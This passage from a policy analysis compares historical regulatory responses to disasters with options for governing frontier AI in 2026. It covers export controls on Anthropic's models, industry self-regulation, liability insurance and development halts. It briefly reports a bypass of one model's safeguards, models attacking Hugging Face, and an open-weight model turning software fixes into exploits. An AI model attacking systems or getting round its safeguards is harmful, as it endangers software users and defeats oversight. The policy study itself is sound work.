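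A bill was already pending when the deaths occurred, but it lacked the requirement that made the 1938 Act famous, government review of new drugs before sale. The drafters had left out a broad licensing system, which Cavers thought was politically impossible and perhaps beyond the science of the time. He believed the deaths could have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had found them safe. The House added a similar clause to the old bill, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. Companies then had to apply to the government before selling a new drug and wait, normally 60 days, to see whether it objected.

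It's not clear how much public outcry contributed to this. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* credits the outcry, but Cavers, writing five months after the law passed, suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew about it. The *New York Times* had apparently put the bill on its front page only once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the FDA, stresses the agency's skill at using such opportunities to expand its influence, which fits the sequence of events better than a public uprising does. The deaths gave the agency's allies in Congress an opening, and they already had a bill to which they could add the new clause.

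The table compares these reforms with the ones that followed the three modern disasters.

| Reform | Overseer before the disaster | Proposal already under way | Time from disaster to reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act, 1838 | None | Presidential request for a law | 73 days |
| Steamboat Act, 1852 | Inspectors appointed by local judges | Senate bill | 33 days |
| Steamboat Inspection Service, 1871 | Local inspectors applying federal standards | Existing Act to build on | Almost 6 years |
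| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Weak FDA | Bill of 1933, without the approval clause | About 8 months |
| NRC reorganisation plan, 1980 | NRC | No drafted plan | 18 months until it took effect |
| Law creating the TSA, 2001 | FAA | FAA rule on screening companies, which Congress went beyond | 69 days |
| Order dividing the MMS, 2010 | MMS | Draft safety rule, but no plan for the division | 29 days |

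Seven reforms are too few to support statistical conclusions, and the steamboat cases come from a time when the federal government was tiny. Congress passed a steamboat law quickly in 1838 even though no regulator existed, but without one it had little expertise to draw on and nobody competent to carry out the law.

### Legal authority over frontier AI in mid-2026

In June 2026, no American law was designed to let an agency inspect frontier AI developers and stop them from releasing a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested models only by agreement with their developers.

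Before May 2026 some officials had compared their plans for overseeing AI to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. President Trump's executive order of 2 June was much weaker. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up two things:

- A classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyberattacks and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models".
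- A voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access and that some people in the industry had pushed for 14. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) regards the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The 60-day deadline for the arrangement fell on 1 August, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July.

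The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section. The order separately preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

State laws mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, but the Act doesn't let officials block a release. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until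 2027.

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are a domain regulator's powers, but they took effect three weeks after the July attack, and the Commission can't stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

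### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two models. These were Mythos 5, an advanced model that Anthropic had shared with few users, and Fable 5, a more restricted version released widely that week. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

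The order came after a reported bypass of Fable's safeguards, not after a disaster. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. It had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government didn't publish its evidence.

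The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), written before the legal basis was public, pointed to the department's power over exports that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. The letter actually relied on two other provisions, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a reprint of an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown:

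- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department put temporary restrictions on emerging or foundational technologies that national security depends on.
- Section 744.22(b) of the department's own export regulations, under which it can require a licence if it sees too great a risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

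Both provisions existed before the order, but the department used them in a new way. It had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights (the trained parameters) or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote access as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that using cloud software without receiving the technology was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The order applied to every foreigner, although the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

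The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026).

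The Commerce Department came close to controlling a frontier developer. It took two models off the market, reviewed at least one of them and obtained promises about later ones. It did this even though no regulator dedicated to AI existed and no one had been hurt.

The episode is weak evidence of a general power over AI. The order reached American users only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. A developer that could check nationality might have kept serving Americans, and one with only American staff could have kept using the model internally. Export law also has no standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic complied the same day, so we don't know whether the order would have survived in court.

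The government may also have singled Anthropic out. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some observers suspected a connection. But OpenAI got no such letter, and at the government's request it still limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like the government picking customers. After seeing what had happened to Anthropic, a developer had good reason to agree to a nominally voluntary request.

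### Slower reform or a different authority

The lack of a domain regulator probably won't delay the first official response to an AI incident by much. The Commerce Department acted within days of Fable's release, faster than Salazar ordered the break-up of the MMS. The department needed an existing law it could stretch and a company willing to comply.

The officials who made lasting reforms to the older institutions had inspectors, incident files and draft rules to start from. American AI policy in mid-2026 had much less of each. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) mentions a bipartisan discussion draft from June that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override some state laws. A shocking incident could lead Congress to add a licensing clause to a bill like that, as it did with the food and drug bill in 1938. But the FDA already had staff who could enforce the new clause, while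 an AI agency would have to hire them, probably in competition with the companies it inspected.

The argument that a clean start is an advantage was stronger before June 2026. It holds that a new agency wouldn't inherit the conflicts of interest that ruined the MMS, and that no older regulator would fight to keep its territory, as the Federal Trade Commission did in the 1930s. But the executive order gave the NSA and several departments a role in testing and releasing models, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can block access to them. If these bodies take charge after an incident, they will have reasons to resist handing their work to a new agency, and Congress may feel less urgency about creating one.

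This difference mainly affects who is likely to take control first. In the first year or two after a serious incident, that will most likely be whichever body already has usable legal powers and enough staff, even if Congress gave it those powers for something else. A purpose-built regulator is still possible, but the TSA's creation 69 days after 9/11 is weak evidence that one would appear within a year, because the FAA had been regulating passenger searches since 1973.

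## Case histories on the number of companies and how they police one another

American utilities created INPO to inspect one another's nuclear plants, and many people credit it with making the plants much safer. Anyone who expects AI developers to do the same has to assume they have similar reasons. In the best-known account of the utilities' reasons, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that after Three Mile Island the utilities came to see the worst-run plants as a threat to all of them.

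### How INPO works

In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in detail because it wanted something similar for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site and a week or two reviewing their findings. INPO had about 400 employees and an annual budget of $99 million. It could attract experts because it matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies usually can't do.

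INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, and never published the grades. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, and INPO had given none since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

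Sites with good grades also pay less for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly and which covers damage to their own plants. A utility that leaves INPO has to show NEIL that it has arranged equally good oversight, which no utility had ever tried to do.

Utilities could be this open because they mostly didn't compete for customers. Each had its own territory, and state regulators set its prices. They also expected a bad accident at one plant to bring new rules and public opposition that might close the others. These conditions made cooperation possible, but it took the Three Mile Island accident to bring it about. The same conditions existed before 1979, when, according to the officials Rees spoke to, each utility kept to itself.

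American reactors had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns in the following decades. It's hard to say how much of that decline was due to INPO, since the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years.

### Peach Bottom and the threat from the regulator

INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 its inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" there, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* kept by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. INPO sent letters, scheduled extra inspections and met the company's managers, but wasn't satisfied with their response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it, and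 in 1988 several of the company's leaders lost their jobs. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites Rees's account that INPO had taken the unusual step of sharing its unheeded warnings with the company's board and the NRC.

INPO had known about the trouble for more than two years before the plant shut. Its warnings and the judgement of other executives made it very hard for the company's leaders to keep their jobs, but the government ordered the shutdown. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), repeat Rees's image of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

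Some people in the industry give the regulator much less credit. Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and harsh private reviews, and explicitly not to federal authority or penalties. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. This is good evidence that INPO got top executives' attention, but it doesn't show that they would have been as attentive if nobody could have closed their plants.

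The experience of the Millstone plant in Connecticut supports Rees. Safety problems built up there because workers feared that managers would punish them for reporting any, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017). The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record. Repairs and lost revenue while the reactors were shut each cost the owner far more, and together they nearly bankrupted it. INPO had been inspecting American plants for well over a decade by then, but its inspections hadn't prevented the problems.

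Electric utilities have also tried policing themselves without a regulator behind them. After political opposition blocked government rules on the toxic ash from their coal plants, an industry group drew up a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants and belonged to INPO. One dam failure is not a controlled comparison, but it is difficult to reconcile with the idea that INPO's record is due to utilities being unusually responsible companies.

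### Offshore drilling after 2010

The oil spill commission wanted offshore drilling to have a body like INPO. Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010) reported that the commission's staff thought this body should be able to reward and punish companies, and that some commissioners thought the government might have to require membership before a company could drill in risky areas. The commission also insisted that the body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group, which wrote many of the safety standards that the government adopted as rules. An industry representative admitted to the commission that these standards increasingly described what almost every operator could easily achieve.

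API itself set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. In 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining strong safety culture for offshore oil and gas operations* recommended making the center independent and membership compulsory. The center's director replied that he would love every company to join, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016). Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on the industry, credits the center with improving companies' safety-management systems and spreading lessons between them, but says it fell short in gathering safety data.

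Oil companies have more to keep secret from one another than nuclear utilities do. A utility runs a reactor of a familiar design at a fixed site, while an oil company may be drilling in a new place with methods it wants to keep from its rivals. The offshore industry also included about 75 operators in 2016, along with 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors. Several operators may use the same contractor, so its mistakes can cause accidents at any of them. BP was in charge of the well that blew out in 2010, but Transocean owned the rig and employed 9 of the 11 people who died. Halliburton supplied the cement, and a version of it had repeatedly failed tests in the company's own laboratory. An association of operators would have had no direct power over either contractor.

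The number of companies can't explain every difference in safety, though. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes this to different safety cultures and regulatory systems. If that is right, the same company can be much safer under a better regulator.

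### Responsible Care

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, in areas such as pollution and emergency planning. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution, but not by any set amount. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".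 The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so.

Economists would expect problems with such a programme, because badly run companies might join to improve their image, and companies might save money by adopting the codes only on paper. Sociologists who study institutions are often more hopeful, because embarrassment, new norms and shared advice can change what managers do without formal punishment.

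King and Lenox tested these ideas with government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and compared each plant's actual emissions with that estimate.

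Companies whose plants were dirtier than normal for their type were more likely to take part. In the main analysis, participants also improved more slowly than other companies. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, so their claim that the programme didn't help is stronger than any claim that it did harm. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so participants could point to real progress even though outsiders were doing at least as well.

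The study measured routine pollution, and a programme could fail to reduce that while still preventing disasters. King and Lenox couldn't rule out that participants had simply been more careful to report their emissions. The chemical industry later replaced the codes and added a security programme in which outsiders checked compliance, as an industry spokesman pointed out in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

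*Changing Business as Usual* is more favorable to Responsible Care and credits its success to pressure between executives. This explanation is hard to accept because the best data on pollution show no success. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties and "informed outsiders" who can check what companies do. Responsible Care had no equivalent of the NRC, which filled this role for INPO.

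### Frontier AI developers

The table compares frontier AI with the three older industries. The figures for nuclear power are from about 2010, and those for offshore drilling are from 2016.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Offshore drilling | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 utilities | About 75 operators and over 1,000 contractors | About 1,500, roughly a tenth of them in the programme | About half a dozen in the United States, with others in China and Europe |
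| Competition between them | Weak | Strong | Strong | Very strong |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Fairly strong | Strong | Uncertain |
| Insurance tied to membership | Yes | No | No | No |
| Government threat behind the self-regulator | The NRC can shut a plant | The Interior Department can halt drilling but didn't require membership | Pollution laws, with no link to the codes | Export controls and informal pressure |

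AI has an advantage only in the first row. There are few major American developers, and small groups often find it easier to cooperate. One or two members may also care enough about the result to pay most of the cost themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum is AI's closest equivalent to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on testing models and supports safety research, and in 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It doesn't inspect or grade its members. Its only apparent sanction is to exclude a company, which would do the company little harm, since no insurer or government agency requires membership. The Forum therefore looks more like Responsible Care in the 1990s than like INPO.

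Staffing the Forum with inspectors would be difficult. INPO borrows many of its inspectors from other utilities, but an engineer on loan from one AI developer would see the most valuable secrets of a direct rival. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to punish a company or delay its product can look like a cartel. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for independent auditors, who would avoid some of these problems.

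### Whether a backlash would give developers a common fate

Bhardwaj believes that one disaster could discredit all the large AI developers. The chemical industry's experience suggests he may be right about public opinion. After Bhopal, people who had never heard of Union Carbide thought worse of chemical companies in general, and the public might judge AI developers just as indiscriminately.

But a shared reputation wasn't enough to make Responsible Care work. It may explain why companies start such programmes, since Nash found that trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusted. Once a programme exists, every member benefits from the better image, even those that do nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

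The consequences of a bad reputation also differ. A utility needs a licence to run a reactor, and it can't move the reactor to a friendlier state. Chemical companies went on selling their products while most Americans disliked them, and AI developers could probably do the same. If a disaster ruined one AI developer, its rivals might gain many of its customers, because switching models is quite easy, whereas a nuclear utility could never take over another's customers after a meltdown.

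The government could still give developers a common fate by treating them all alike after an incident, but the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 applied only to Anthropic. A developer that expects the government to single out the offender has much less reason to worry about how its rivals behave.

### Liability and insurance

The law can also give companies a common fate by making them pay for one another's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 eventually did this for nuclear power. Companies had been reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could produce claims far beyond what they or their insurers could pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares several industries and considers nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI.

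Under the Act, a plant operator's insurance pays the victims no matter who was at fault, even if it was the company that designed the reactor or made a faulty valve. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator has to buy as much private insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million per site, from a pool of insurers. If claims exceed that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Liability is capped at the sum of the two layers, roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims beyond that.

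Congress agreed on the second layer of insurance in 1975, so when Three Mile Island melted down, utilities already stood to lose money from an accident at another company's plant. They still hadn't started inspecting one another, which suggests that shared liability does little if companies think an accident is very unlikely. Insurers paid about $71 million for the accident and never needed the second layer.

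Offshore drilling had a cap on liability but no industry pool to share the cost of accidents. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company had to pay the full cost of removing spilled oil, but it owed at most $75 million for other damage unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken a safety rule. BP said it wouldn't rely on this limit. It agreed in June 2010 to set up a $20 billion compensation fund, pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2012, and settled federal and state claims for $20.8 billion in 2015. By 2018 it estimated the disaster's total cost at about $65 billion.

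The people BP compensated were lucky that it was so rich. Only a handful of oil companies could have paid for a major accident out of their own funds. Congress considered raising the cap on oil spill liability to as much as $10 billion or abolishing it, but the effort stalled after smaller companies said they couldn't afford the insurance. The payments punished BP severely and warned other companies, but they gave nobody any new power to inspect an oil company.

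Trout proposes to adapt the nuclear system to AI. His scheme covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, and victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Developers would have to insure against this liability. Trout argues that liability without insurance wouldn't make them careful enough, since a company can't lose more than it owns. He also expects the most successful developers to be the ones that underestimate the danger most, and a premium would make them pay for the risk in advance. He wants the cap to be well above what a developer could pay alone, but thinks that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would mostly reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

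Insurers could become a sort of regulator under this scheme. They have too few past disasters to calculate premiums from, so they would need to study how AI systems fail and inspect developers. Nuclear insurers already do this with power plants. Trout doesn't claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that insurers and developers may disagree about whether something was an "AI incident". Someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published) can remove its safeguards, so it seems harsh to hold the developer alone responsible for what happens next. Insurers also may not want to cover AI. In late 2025, several large American insurers sought permission to exclude it from ordinary business policies.

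The small number of AI developers would be a serious problem if they had to share the cost of an accident as nuclear operators do. Utilities can spread that cost across more than 90 reactors. Split equally among six AI developers, $16 billion would come to about $2.7 billion each, and $200 billion to about $33 billion each. Google could probably pay $33 billion, but a bill that size might bankrupt a developer that depends on its investors. The government would then pay the bill or rescue the company.

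If frontier AI developers couldn't legally operate without insurance, an insurer could demand an inspection, insist on changes and stop a developer by cancelling its policy. But this arrangement would still depend on government, because Congress would first have to make the insurance compulsory and a public body would have to enforce the requirement.

### Bargaining power and dependence

Half a dozen companies are much easier to supervise than 1,500. A small agency could keep staff at every major American developer, and the Commerce Department got two of the leading models switched off with a single letter.

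Large companies can also act together quickly when they want something from the government. In July 2010, less than a week after BP capped its leaking well, four other big oil companies promised $1 billion for a shared system to contain future deepwater blowouts. They had a strong interest in being allowed to drill again. The oil spill commission welcomed the plan but feared that the money would run out once people forgot the spill, as had happened with a similar promise after the *Exxon Valdez*.

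Having so few companies also gives each one more bargaining power with the government. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If soldiers or intelligence analysts come to rely on a model, halting its developer's operations would also deprive them of a tool. After an incident, the government would probably need the developer's engineers to find out what went wrong, just as it needed BP's equipment and experts to stop the leak in 2010.

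BP was also a major supplier of fuel to the American military, which gave the government a reason not to cut the company off completely. In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency barred BP from new federal contracts, citing the company's conduct in the disaster. Existing contracts continued, and the agency lifted the ban in March 2014.

The government will depend less on any one AI developer if several have competitive models. It was able to blacklist Anthropic as a military supplier in February 2026 partly because other companies offered similar models. If one developer had a large lead, officials would have far less freedom. In June the Commerce Department let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again before anyone else. This may have been because the government or companies important to it needed the model, but the department may just have been cautious.

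Who takes charge after an incident may depend on which of these two effects matters more. If ease of supervision matters more, an existing agency could take control with a small staff, and Congress could create a new one fairly cheaply. If dependence matters more, officials are likely to negotiate with the developers and accept promises, and the developers will keep most of the control. The security services could gain influence in either case, because they are already customers and could supervise a model closely without having to stop using it.

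An industry body as powerful as INPO is less likely than any of these, unless the government can shut a developer down and requires it to belong. Some developers paused their own work in 2026, but no developer could make a rival do so.

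## Case histories on halting a technology within one country's borders

A government can often stop a whole industry. After all three disasters, the American government halted at least part of the activity involved. It could act quickly because the activity took place on its own territory and already needed its permission.

### Airspace, licences and leases

At about 9:45 a.m. on 11 September 2001, minutes after a plane hit the Pentagon, the FAA's national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. Controllers brought down about 4,500 aircraft, and more than 200 flights from overseas landed in Canada instead. Airlines could fly again from 13 September if they met new security rules. Sliney didn't need a new law, because the FAA already controlled the country's airspace and pilots had to obey its controllers.

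The legal position was similar for reactors and oil wells. Nobody may run a civilian reactor without an NRC licence, which the agency can suspend immediately if safety requires it. Oil companies drill in deep Gulf waters under federal leases, and the Interior Department's rules let it suspend work that threatens serious, irreparable or immediate harm.

All three halts also protected Americans whether or not other countries joined in. A reactor that isn't running in Pennsylvania can't melt down there, whatever France does with its own. This step in the argument looks weakest when applied to AI.

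### The pause in reactor licensing

After Three Mile Island the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped giving operating licences to newly built reactors while it studied the accident. The pause ended in February 1980, about 11 months after the accident, when the agency let the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee begin low-power tests. In August 1980 North Anna 2 in Virginia got the first full-power licence since the accident, and more than 40 other reactors got theirs over the next nine years.

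Most reactors that already had a licence kept running. An exception was the undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which was already shut for refuelling on the day of the accident and which the NRC didn't let restart until October 1985. Its owner, which also owned the damaged reactor, therefore waited six and a half years, compared with less than one year for the rest of the industry.

The pause after Three Mile Island cost utilities money, since they were paying interest on finished plants that earned nothing, but they kept their customers. A utility in Virginia did not fall behind a French one while it waited, and its reactor was no more out of date at the end of the pause than at the beginning.

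A government could copy this design for AI by leaving existing models in use and stopping new ones. But 11 months is a long time in AI. A pause as long as the NRC's could have covered OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and several versions in between.

### The deepwater moratorium

On 28 May 2010, 38 days after the Deepwater Horizon exploded, US Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling of new wells for six months. Companies had to stop work on 33 exploratory wells but could keep pumping oil from finished wells.

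Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, brought the first legal challenge, and other service companies joined the case. One group of them, the Chouest companies, employed more than 10,000 people, according to *Order and Reasons* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010). On 22 June the judge prohibited the government from enforcing the moratorium in water deeper than 500 feet until a full trial (Feldman, 2010).

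Feldman thought the companies could probably show that Salazar had acted arbitrarily. ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), a legal journal's summary of the ruling, gives two of his reasons: the government had produced no evidence that Salazar had weighed safety against the official policy of making leases available for development, and nothing suggested that Salazar had considered alternatives. Feldman also objected to treating every deepwater rig as an imminent danger because one had failed, when nobody yet knew exactly why. The department had damaged its own case by implying that outside engineers supported the six-month halt, which several publicly denied.

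The government told drilling companies the same day that the suspension no longer had any legal effect. An appeals court refused to reinstate it on 8 July. Four days later Salazar replaced the May order with a new one, supported by more evidence, that would last until 30 November. The new order defined the halt by type of drilling equipment instead of water depth, but covered mostly the same rigs. When the companies complained that this defied the injunction, the government replied, in a brief in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, that the injunction applied only to the May order, which Salazar had rescinded.

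Interior Secretary Ken Salazar lifted the second order suspending deepwater drilling on 12 October 2010, seven weeks early. Companies then had to meet new safety rules before they could get a permit, and the Interior Department didn't approve a well of the kind it had suspended until 28 February 2011. The interruption therefore lasted about nine months, twice as long as the formal moratorium of four and a half months.

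Forecasts of job losses from the drilling halt varied a lot. An early estimate inside the Interior Department was about 23,000. In September 2010 a group of government economists estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs and a fall of about $1.8 billion in drilling companies' spending over six months. The economists had noticed that rig owners were keeping most of their crews because they expected to need them again soon.

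*The Labor Market Effects of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014), by the economist Joseph Aldy, found that employment and wages rose, on balance, in the Louisiana parishes that depended most on oil. The moratorium may still have hurt jobs and wages, because Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium, and BP was spending huge sums on the clean-up in the same places. But the finding does suggest that a rich region can get through a halt of a few months quite easily.

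An American halt on AI would probably end up in court too, and Feldman's objection would be serious. If one developer's model had caused the harm, the government would have to explain why other developers' models were also dangerous, perhaps within weeks and before anyone understood the failure. Like Salazar's 500-foot limit, a halt on all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would be simple but hard to connect to the cause of an accident. A halt on models that share a particular faulty safeguard would be easier to defend, but officials would need to know a lot about how each model worked.

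### Copying, foreign development and mixed uses

A few rigs left the Gulf during the moratorium, including one for Egypt and one for the Republic of Congo. The oil they would have drilled for stayed under the seabed, and a blowout off Egypt wouldn't have polluted Louisiana. AI development halted in one country can continue in another, and an incident there could still cause harm in the first.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The FDA could recover nearly all of the Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937 because the bottles, unlike model weights, could not be copied.

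Foreign models can also do harm in the United States. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 was used on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. It turned the fixes for six releases into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. A halt on American models would leave criminals free to use GLM-5.3 and might keep better tools from the people trying to repair the software first.

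After the older disasters, the government could also stop civilian activity without stopping the military. The Navy's reactors don't need NRC licences, so the licensing pause didn't affect them, and fighter jets patrolled the empty skies on 11 September. Soldiers and civilians used different machines then, but they may use the same AI model. A single model can help a chemist design a drug, draft a company's contracts, summarise reports for an intelligence analyst and find flaws in software. Someone who wants to repair a flaw may ask the model nearly the same question as someone who wants to exploit it.

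Officials could exempt the armed forces, or halt only the training of new models and let everyone keep using existing ones. Hospitals and companies would lose much less that way. But if an existing model caused the incident, a halt on training would leave it in use.

### A worked example: a six-month halt

Suppose that after an incident the government froze all American models at their current level for six months. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If open-weight models kept improving at the same pace, they would reach the frozen level after about four months and be about two months past it when the freeze ended.

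This depends on several assumptions:

- The halt applies to all American developers and stops work inside the companies as well as public releases. If they went on training models in private, they could release better ones on the day it ended.
- Developers abroad don't join in. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies.
- The index measures the abilities that matter. It combines results from many tests, and a follower could match the overall score while remaining worse at, say, finding security flaws.
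- Followers don't depend on the leaders. In practice they may train on the answers of stronger models, a method called distillation. They could go on learning from the frozen models until they drew level, but then they would have nobody to copy and would probably slow down. On the other hand, they might speed up if customers, investors and researchers left the frozen American companies.

Even at an "unchanged pace", open models could also take longer than four months to catch up. The four-month lag is the time since closed models were where open ones are now. The time needed to catch up depends on the size of the gap and how fast the followers improve. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, raised the score of its open-weight Kimi models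 from 148.2 to 151.6 between late January and 20 April 2026. At that rate, 8 points would take about six and a half months. This estimate is rough because it relies on two models, and each score could be off by several points.

Other measurements of the lag also differ. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that an open-weight model from June 2026 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The open model scored 51 and the best closed model scored 60, so this shorter lag doesn't mean that followers would reach a frozen frontier in 3.4 months. In cyber skills, Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public tests with private ones, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps partly because of how outside companies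 run the open models.

| Basis for the estimate | Time to reach the frozen level | Position after six months |
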